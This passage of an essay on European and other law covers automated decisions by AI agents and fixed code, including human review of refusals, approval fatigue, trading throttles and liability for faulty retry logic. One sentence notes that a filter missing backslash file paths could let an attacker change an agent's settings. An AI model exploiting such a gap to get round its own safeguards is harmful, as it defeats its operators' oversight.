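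People also don't necessarily trust computers more than other advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Replacing the lender's model with a junior employee who reads payslips might therefore not make the clerk any more alert.

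Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items are often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Similarly, as the lender's model becomes more accurate, its clerks could miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes because they have less reason to expect one.

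### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so people have to do a large number of small reviews. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these requests. The company saw a risk of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, so it let a second model handle some approvals.

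As with the Polish clerks, we can't tell from the approval rate how many mistakes people missed. Most requests from a programming agent are harmless, so an attentive user should approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users let the agent act without asking more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions to more than 40%. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, up from 5%. Experienced users seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

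Stepping in only when something looks odd may be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, since a bad edit is often easy to undo and usually harms the person who approved it. Article 22 is stricter because it protects someone other than the reviewer. The lender's clerk could approve 99 refusals without reading them and suffer no consequences, and checking only the odd-looking cases would amount to the spot checks that the ICO rejects.

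### The clerk in variant D

Variant D can fall on either side of the legal line, depending on how the lender sets up the clerk's job.

| The clerk's job | Can the clerk find the misread income? | Can the clerk change the refusal? | Is the involvement meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees "40.9%, limit 40%" and confirms | No | In theory | No |
| Opens the payslip and can correct the income, but must apply the 40% limit | Yes | Only if a figure is wrong | Probably |
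| Opens the payslip, can correct the income and can make exceptions to the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the clerk does this for every refusal |

The case in the middle row is the difficult one, and it arises only with a fixed rule. A clerk who must apply the 40% limit can help the applicant whose payslip was misread, but perhaps not the woman who started work in mid-March, because her payslip really does show €1,200. The Article 29 Working Party refers to taking other factors into account, and the ICO refers to discretion, which both suggest that checking the figures may not be enough. However, officials often apply strict legal limits without discretion, and people don't call their decisions automated if the officials establish the facts themselves. A clerk who reads the income from the payslip and works out the percentage has probably established the facts too. The lender would be safer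 if the clerk could at least refer unusual cases to someone who can make an exception.

Whichever job the clerk has, the lender needs evidence that the clerk does it. Uber lost on three of the four deactivations partly because it couldn't show what its employees had contributed. A log of which documents the clerk opened, how long each was open, and what the clerk changed would be more convincing than a policy that requires careful review. The clerk also needs enough time for each case, and confirming 240 refusals in an eight-hour day leaves two minutes for each.

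The share of refusals that the clerk overturns is a poor measure of how well the clerk reviews them. Suppose the code refuses 1,500 of 10,000 applicants, and six of those refusals result from a misread payslip. A perfect clerk who applied the 40% limit would overturn those six, or 0.4%, which is even lower than the Polish rate, while a clerk who confirmed every refusal would overturn none. Over a month or two, a manager could hardly tell the two clerks apart from this rate.

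The lender could measure the clerk's attention more directly by planting errors. Airports do something similar when their software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If the lender mixed 100 test files with misread incomes into the clerk's work and the clerk caught 60, it could estimate that

wrong refusals after review = 6 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.4

per 10,000 applications. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and don't make the clerk more alert than usual.

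The clerk's review doesn't cover the 8,500 approvals, which remain solely automated. Approving a loan creates a contract, which is a legal effect even though the applicant wanted it. The lender would therefore still need an exception under Article 22 for those decisions, most likely the one for contracts. If variant D is a high-risk AI system, the lender must also meet the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act, for approvals as well as refusals.

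## Which European laws cover software that is not AI?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not AI made them. But it protects only people, and only from decisions that affect them significantly, so an agent can do a lot of damage that the article doesn't cover. Other EU laws also apply to software regardless of how it works, but each covers a particular activity or kind of harm, so the same hard-coded rule can be subject to strict duties in one business and none in another.

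### Where Article 22 stops

Suppose a company's agent manages its servers, and a fixed rule shuts down and wipes any server that has had no visitors for 30 days. One such server holds the only copy of the company's engineering drawings. The decision to wipe it involves no personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. If the server held customer records, the GDPR's security duties might apply, but Article 22 still wouldn't, because the decision is about a machine rather than a person.

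Small effects are also outside Article 22, even when they add up. For example, an online shop might refuse refunds more than 14 days after delivery, but its programmer mistakenly counted the days from dispatch. If the error denies 100,000 customers a €5 refund each, the shop wrongly keeps €500,000. Whether Article 22 applies depends on the effect on each person, and losing €5 is hardly comparable to being refused a loan.

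Companies have no rights under Article 22. Suppose two bakeries apply for the same loan and the lender refuses both under the 40% rule. The sole trader who owns one bakery can contest the refusal because her business income is personal data, but the other bakery is a limited company and can't. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit doesn't help the company either, because it covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons.

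Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its architecture, since most agents share the same basic design. These factors are the same whether a model or a hand-written rule took the action. Five sets of rules that apply to ordinary software illustrate this.

| Law | What it regulates | Main duty | Who bears it | Date |
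|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Systems that make or support significant decisions about people who work through apps | Have a human decide on suspensions, and explain decisions | Platforms that organise the work | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Restrictions on users' content and accounts | Give reasons and handle complaints | Hosting services and online platforms | Since 17 February 2024 |
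| Cyber Resilience Act | Software and hardware products | Keep products secure and report attacks | Manufacturers | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| MiFID II and its trading rules | Algorithmic trading | Test algorithms, limit orders and be able to stop them | Investment firms | Since 3 January 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products, including software | Compensate people for certain damage | Mainly manufacturers | Products first sold or used after 8 December 2026 |

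The Product Liability Directive provides compensation after harm. The other laws in the table impose duties that apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

### A human before or after the decision

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) protects couriers, drivers and others who work through apps. The EU has about 43 million such workers (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The directive defines automated decision-making systems as those "used to take or support, by electronic means, decisions" that significantly affect these people, for example about their pay or access to work. The definition doesn't mention learning or inference, so it covers software that blocks every driver whose average rating falls below 4.60.

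The directive covers more decisions than Article 22 because it includes the words "or support". Under Article 11 of the directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. This right might have helped the Uber driver who was denied an explanation by the Amsterdam court. The platform must also give workers written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Workers can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

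Article 10(5) goes further and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so even a brief automatic block would break it. Platforms must also tell workers the grounds for suspensions and the main parameters their systems use, which would be hard to do without disclosing a minimum rating.

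The right to an explanation and review excludes people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules. This could affect some self-employed workers, but the requirement for a human decision still covers them. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum for breaches.

Most workers can't yet rely on these rules. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that the other 23 member states missed the 2 December deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania. The Brussels Times reports in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) that the European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". A directive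 generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline still depends mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

The Digital Services Act allows content to be removed fully automatically, but usually requires human involvement if the user complains. If a hosting service removes a post or suspends an account over content that is illegal or breaks its rules, Article 17 requires it to give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, larger online platforms must let users complain and can't decide those complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

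Under the Digital Services Act, a list of forbidden words counts as automated means, just as a model does. Suppose a marketplace bans weapons, and its filter removes every listing that contains the word "knife", including one for a wooden knife block. The seller of the knife block can complain even if it is a limited company, because the Act protects companies as well as people.

### When a bug is a security flaw

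The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) covers any "software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions", including components sold separately. It can therefore cover both a complete agent and a tool that a company sells for use in other firms' agents.

Its duties concern cybersecurity, not whether the software gives the right answer. A limit set at 40% instead of the correct 45% isn't a vulnerability, because nobody can use it to break into anything. But a gap in a security filter could be a vulnerability. If a company sold an agent whose filter missed file paths with backslashes, as Anthropic's sample hook does, an attacker might use the gap to change the agent's settings.

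According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting such a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities, including those in open-source components it didn't write, throughout the product's support period, which is normally at least five years.

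The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect in September, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that they also cover older products. But the Act concerns products on the market, so a lender that writes an agent only for its own use has no manufacturer's duties under it.

### Trading algorithms

Financial law regulates hand-written code in much more detail. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, with little or no human intervention. These details include the price, the quantity and how to manage the order after sending it. A two-line program that buys a share whenever its price falls below €50 meets this definition, just as a neural network can.

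Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective risk controls, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies them. The regulation distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate and send the orders. In an agent, a model might read company news and choose a share, while fixed code generates and sends the order.

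The testing requirements exempt an algorithm only if it makes investment decisions that people then carry out by hand. A model that only suggests trades to a human trader can therefore be exempt, but the fixed code that sends orders to an exchange can't. The AI Act, by contrast, is more likely to cover the model than the fixed code. The difference makes sense because the trading rules are meant to protect the market, and a suggestion doesn't affect the market until someone or something sends an order.

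The European Commission requires firms to have clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they start using it or substantially update it. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Firms must also do conformance testing, which checks that their systems communicate properly with the exchange's. This could catch code that works well on its own but processes the exchange's replies incorrectly.

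Once the algorithm is running, Article 15 of the trading rules requires controls on each order before it reaches the market:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set prices
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on the number of messages that submit, change or cancel orders.

The firm also needs a throttle that counts how many times an algorithm has applied a trading strategy. Once the count reaches a limit the firm set in advance, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

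The firm must also have a "kill functionality" in case these controls fail. The European Commission defines this as the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue. The chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* requires the firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must also have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

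These rules require some hard-coded decisions. A firm that uses a sophisticated model to trade must still place simple limits on it, and its regulator can inspect those limits.

A failure at the American broker Knight Capital shows why such limits are needed even for software that uses no machine learning. In August 2012, an update accidentally reactivated old code that no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. The firm lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

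However, the rules generally let each firm choose its own numerical limits, so a careless firm could set its throttle so high that it almost never stops anything. A regulator could object, but perhaps only after an incident drew its attention to the setting.

### Compensation for burst pipes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It doesn't set rules for testing software. Under its recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but source code by itself counts as information, not a product.

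For example, a family's heating system uses a model to predict when they will be at home. A fixed rule turns the boiler off when the outdoor temperature is above 15°C. One January the internet connection fails, and the code uses a default outdoor temperature of 20°C. The boiler stays off, the pipes freeze and burst, and the repairs cost €8,000.

The family can claim this money from the manufacturer. They don't have to show that the system contains AI, or that the fault was in the model rather than the rule, because the manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including defective components under its control. Under the recitals, a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection.

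The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to help here, because a tester could have found this fault by unplugging the router, though it may sometimes help when a model behaves strangely.

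The directive covers only some kinds of damage. If the pipes had burst in an office used exclusively for business, it would not cover the damage. Someone who loses family photos can claim the cost of recovering them, but no one can claim for files used even partly for work, so the company that lost its engineering drawings when the server was wiped would get nothing.

The directive doesn't help the refused loan applicant either. It treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, so the lender could be one. But under the recitals, discrimination, privacy breaches and "pure economic loss" don't by themselves give rise to liability. Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property or data. The applicant may be able to claim compensation under the GDPR instead.

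A correction in May 2026 settled that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but it left unclear whether software was a product.

### The same order 50 times

A factory uses an agent to buy parts. The model detects that stocks are low and correctly proposes an order for 200 bearings at €50 each, or €10,000 in total. The scaffolding sends the order and waits ten seconds for a confirmation. The supplier accepts the order, but its system takes 12 seconds to reply. The code treats the late reply as a failure and resends the order, up to a limit of 50 attempts.

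After about eight minutes, the factory has ordered 10,000 bearings for €500,000, when it wanted only €10,000 worth. Its spending limit of €15,000 per order didn't stop this, because each order was below it. The model made one good decision, and a retry rule written by a programmer repeated the order 49 times.

No EU law specifically required anyone to test or limit those retries. The GDPR is irrelevant because the decision was about bearings, not personal data. The agent is probably an AI system, but buying parts isn't a high-risk use, and the duties for general-purpose models don't cover a customer's retry rule. If the factory bought the agent from a software company, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply to it, but there was no attack and no obvious security flaw. For agents that process invoices and initiate payments, Nannini and colleagues list legal triggers such as personal data, credit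 assessment and investment advice, none of which fits this mistake.

To recover its loss, the factory therefore depends mainly on contract law. It might argue that the supplier should have noticed that 50 identical orders for 200 bearings in eight minutes were a mistake. It might also sue the software company for supplying a faulty agent, although its contract with that company may limit the damages. The Product Liability Directive stops manufacturers from limiting their liability to people injured by defective products, but it doesn't cover this claim because the factory is a company and its loss is purely economic.

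Now suppose an investment firm's agent makes the same mistake with 200 shares at €50 each. If the code sends *n* identical orders worth *v* each, and a throttle stops it after *k* orders, then

unwanted purchases = (min(*n*, *k*) − 1) × *v*.

With no throttle, or with one set at 60, the firm buys €490,000 of unwanted shares. With a throttle set at five, it buys €40,000. The throttle must also count the orders the code sends. If it counted only the model's proposals, it would record one proposal and let the retries through.

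| | The factory buys bearings | The investment firm buys shares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | No specific duty to test or limit the retries | Testing, limits on orders, a throttle and a kill function |
| After the loss | Contract law | Penalties if the controls were inadequate, and contract law for any claim against the software company |

The investment firm may lose little if it can resell the shares at nearly the same price. A regulator could still penalise it for having no throttle, even if the price rose and the firm made a profit. The factory may find it much harder to get rid of 9,800 bearings.

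## Should duties attach to the whole workflow?

The factory's agent bought €490,000 of unwanted bearings, but EU law had attached no specific duty to connecting it to a supplier and letting it place orders. Some researchers say such gaps arise because laws regulate technical objects, such as a model or a system, instead of what people let an agent do.

The AI Act bases its heaviest duties on facts that providers mostly know before release, such as a model's training compute or a system's intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach "artifact-centric". But an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions it gets later. If the factory gave its purchasing agent access to the company's bank account, the agent could do far more damage, although its purpose would still be to buy parts. Gardhouse and colleagues write that in such cases "heightened risks are not met with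 heightened regulatory obligations."

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing eleven legal and policy frameworks. They argue that the frameworks' definitions miss the mechanisms that make an agent autonomous, such as its permissions and the code that runs its loop. An older, smaller model with permission to edit a database can change things by itself, unlike a leading model that only writes text. Their conclusion that the frameworks can't govern these mechanisms at all is overstated for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties cover the whole system. That probably includes code like the 40% rule if the lender builds everything itself.

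The other part of the critique concerns responsibility. Suppose a loan applicant earns 27,000 Swedish kronor a month, which is €2,400 at the current rate of 11.25 kronor to the euro. The lender's model reads the payslip correctly and sends the figure to another company's currency converter. The converter uses an old rate of 11.5 and returns €2,348, so repayments of €960 come to 40.9% of income and the code refuses the loan. The model's developer and the lender's programmers all did their work correctly.

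Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or responsibility for them. They consider toolmakers the hardest case, because a company that only supplies a tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from such suppliers to the provider of a high-risk system. The lender can ask for a clause about exchange rates only if it foresees the problem.

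### Any computation that replaces a human decision

Alternatively, a law can define the technology it regulates by what that technology does. From 1 January 2027, California will impose new duties on businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about people. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition, which covers any technology that handles personal data and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking", entirely or substantially. This definition applies to fixed rules as well as models.

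The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) removed the definition of artificial intelligence from the rules because it no longer needed one. One commenter worried that companies would now claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its response to public comments, that the rules apply whether or not the technology uses AI. European lenders have an incentive to argue the opposite, that their software isn't AI.

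The duties fall on the business that uses the technology. It must assess the risks, notify people beforehand and explain the logic and outcome if they ask. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a human. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* adds that a company supplying the technology to another business for such decisions must give that business any facts it has that the risk assessment requires. This disclosure helps with the many-hands problem, although the maker of a currency converter could argue that its tool doesn't replace anyone's decision.

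Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs federal departments, not businesses. It applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, even if an official has the final say. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these range from "deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI systems". Software qualifies if it replaces or assists human judgement, and a rule can qualify if people used their judgement to write it. The directive also protects businesses that deal with a department, such as an incorporated bakery applying for a federal grant.

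The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score determines which of four levels of safeguards a department must provide, and the department must publish the assessment before it starts using the system.

However, the Canadian guide excludes software that applies "straightforward criteria as defined in laws or regulations", such as a minimum age of 18. Spain's BOSCO program shows the danger of this exception. It misapplied the legal conditions for an electricity discount, which officials might have considered straightforward until someone compared the program's results with the law.

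### A list of everything the agent can do

Duties could also depend on an agent's external actions. Nannini and colleagues recommend an inventory of these actions to help providers comply with existing law. A legislature could make this a separate duty by requiring providers to list every action and to test and limit each one according to the harm it could cause.

Their table of common agents suggests how this might work. A typical finance agent extracts data from an invoice, checks it against a purchase order, sends it for approval and triggers the payment. Reading the invoice has no effect outside the company, but the payment does, so the strictest controls would apply to the payment and to any earlier step that could cause a wrong one.

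For the factory's agent, the entry for "send an order" would include the spending limit of €15,000 per order and the limit of 50 attempts. Together they allow a single purchasing decision to commit the factory to

50 × €15,000 = €750,000.

Anyone who had to write down that figure would probably have questioned the retry rule, even without predicting the supplier's slow reply or knowing whether the model or the code was more likely to fail.

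The agent's provider would write the first inventory, but a customer that connected a new tool would have to add that tool to the inventory. The factory would then take on more duties when it gave the agent access to its bank account. Gardhouse and colleagues find this link between permissions and duties missing.

A provider could describe the actions on such a list so generally that the list became useless, for example by writing "sends a message to another system" instead of "refuses a loan". The list can also miss harm that results from doing nothing. If a filter discards a loan application because of its file format, the agent may send no message, but the applicant still doesn't get the loan. The law would therefore have to require an entry for every way a case can end, including without a message.

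### Duties on the developer as an organisation

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying regulation to the companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than to particular models. Its sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for broadly capable AI. Such a company might have to protect its technical secrets and vet its staff, as well as test its models.

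Scaffolding is one of their reasons for rejecting thresholds based on a model's training compute. They point out that o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, was better at coding than many larger models. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model. If a developer uses its own model to trade on financial markets, the risks depend partly on the developer's other software, strategies and staff. A duty on the company can cover all of these.

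Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal wouldn't cover the lender, which develops no powerful AI. They expressly leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so their proposal addresses a different problem from the 40% rule. Gardhouse and colleagues see California's and New York's frontier laws as a move towards regulating developers, but warn that these laws may not cover capable agents from smaller companies.

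Organisation-level duties can also be weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

A legislature could place similar duties on the organisation that uses an agent. Europe's trading rules already make an investment firm responsible for its algorithms, order limits and kill function together. A legislature could likewise require a lender to name someone responsible for every automated refusal, whatever software produced it.

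### The four variants under each approach

The table shows who would be responsible if the lender built its own agent and bought only the language model. For Canada, the example is a federal department using the same software to decide on a benefit.

| Variant | Function, as in California | Function, as in Canada | The agent's actions | Large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model reads the payslip | The lender | The department | The lender, as provider of the agent | The model's developer, but not for the 40% rule |
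| B: the model produces a risk score | The lender | The department | The lender | Probably nobody, if the model only scores risk |
| C: the applicant types in the income | The lender | The department if officials chose the limit, but probably not if a law set it | Nobody, unless the duty includes software without a model | Nobody |
| D: a clerk confirms each refusal | The lender for approvals, and for refusals the clerk doesn't properly review | The department | The lender | The model's developer, but not for the 40% rule |

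The Californian column uses the state's definition but leaves out an exemption. California's privacy law doesn't apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that act probably covers a payslip sent to a lender. The column would be accurate as it stands if an employer used the same four designs to reject job applicants.

Only a functional definition clearly covers variant C, in which the applicant types in the income. That is its main advantage, because a mistyped limit harms applicants in variants A and C equally. The inventory is better for the factory, whose agent makes no decisions about people. The two could be combined, with the functional definition determining when people have rights and the inventory determining what a company must test.

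Under either approach, most of the duties would fall on the organisation that assembles the workflow, in this case the lender. This is sensible because the lender can compare the converter's exchange rate with the current one and knows that a 2% error matters near the 40% limit, while the converter's maker doesn't know that the limit exists.

### Spreadsheets and calculators

Businesses objected that California's definition would cover ordinary tools they had used for decades. Commenters to the CPPA mentioned hiring platforms and software that calculates routine bonuses, and one argued that the rules should exclude decisions based solely on a calculator. If every formula needed a risk assessment, small companies would spend money on paperwork for software that hardly anyone considers dangerous.

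The final rules exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they "do not replace human decision making", according to the National Law Review. A March 2024 draft from the regulator (CPPA, 2024) gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. By November, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) described a spreadsheet that compares junior employees with successful managers to decide whom to promote. The agency later deleted the examples but kept the condition so that businesses couldn't use the listed tools to avoid the rules. An employee dismissed by a formula needs an explanation just as much when the formula is in a spreadsheet as when it is in an AI agent.

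The definition of a "decision" matters more than whether the software is simple. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that defined a decision as almost anything with a material effect on someone's access to a service or job. Although the bill covered only AI, they argue that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.

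The objection about bonuses is partly right, though. California counts decisions about pay as significant, so a formula for a routine bonus could be covered if nobody reviews the results. The state already exempts software that provides or denies housing based only on whether a home is vacant and the payment has arrived. Similar exemptions for low-stakes decisions would help small businesses more precisely than a general exemption for spreadsheets. Canada's four levels are another way to keep the burden proportionate.

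### Which way would developers move the decision?

A more serious objection is that duties on fixed code could make agents less safe. The lender can test the 40% rule more thoroughly than any other part of variant A. With incomes up to €10,000 and repayments up to €5,000, both in whole euros, there are about 50 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can check them all against the written policy. Nobody can do this for every possible payslip. If the law made the rule expensive to keep, the lender might delete it and instead tell the model in a prompt to refuse unaffordable loans, an instruction the model might not follow consistently.

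This is a good argument against imposing heavier duties on code than on models, but not against a functional definition, under which the lender would owe the same duties after moving the decision into the model. Those duties would probably be harder to meet there, since testing a model's refusals takes far more work than testing a one-line rule. Equal duties can therefore still give developers a reason to use fixed code.

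Exempting fixed code creates the opposite incentive, to move the final decision from the model into code. Suppose the law imposed duties costing €50,000 a year on any lender whose model made the final decision, but none if code made it. A lender whose model answers yes or no could have it produce a score from 0 to 100 instead, then add one line of code that refuses everyone below 50. If the model scored exactly the applicants it used to refuse below 50, the outcomes would be identical and the lender would save €50,000 a year. The AI Act's rules on credit scores would probably prevent lenders from avoiding the duties this way, but the exemption would encourage similar changes wherever no such rule applied.

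Some lenders would respond to the exemption by replacing an opaque model with a readable rule, which might be an improvement. But the exemption would also remove the duties to test and explain the rule. The law could reward simple rules by requiring less documentation, since there is less to document, without exempting them.

California's definition also gives businesses an incentive to add a person to the process. The law firm Littler suggests that employers weigh the burden of meaningful human involvement against the cost of complying. Some commenters warned the CPPA that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The agency replied that a reviewer must take the time needed to analyse the output. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the agency narrowed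 the definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Canada's directive avoids the incentive to add a person by also covering software that only assists an official.

### Could sector law be enough?

General duties may also be unnecessary. Financial regulators already know which limits a trading algorithm needs, and a general law is unlikely to specify them as well as the regulators can. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves suggest looking to contract law, tort law and financial regulation, because these already govern the environments where agents work. A new law for all workflows might add a second set of documents without making any trade or loan safer.

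This argument is convincing where a sector has detailed rules, as algorithmic trading does, and a general law could treat compliance with those rules as sufficient. But sector rules exist mostly where earlier software caused trouble or lawmakers expected it to. Companies can now use the same kind of agent to trade shares, order bearings and refuse refunds, and only share trading has rules requiring a throttle.

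That difference may be acceptable for the factory. It chose its agent, it can negotiate a contract with the software company, and it loses its own money if the retry limit is too high. The shoppers have no say in how the shop builds its software, and each loses only a €5 refund because a programmer counted from the wrong date, which is too little to make investigating worthwhile. A general duty to test the steps that determine an outcome would most help people in their position, but California's definition wouldn't provide it, because refusing a small refund isn't a significant decision.
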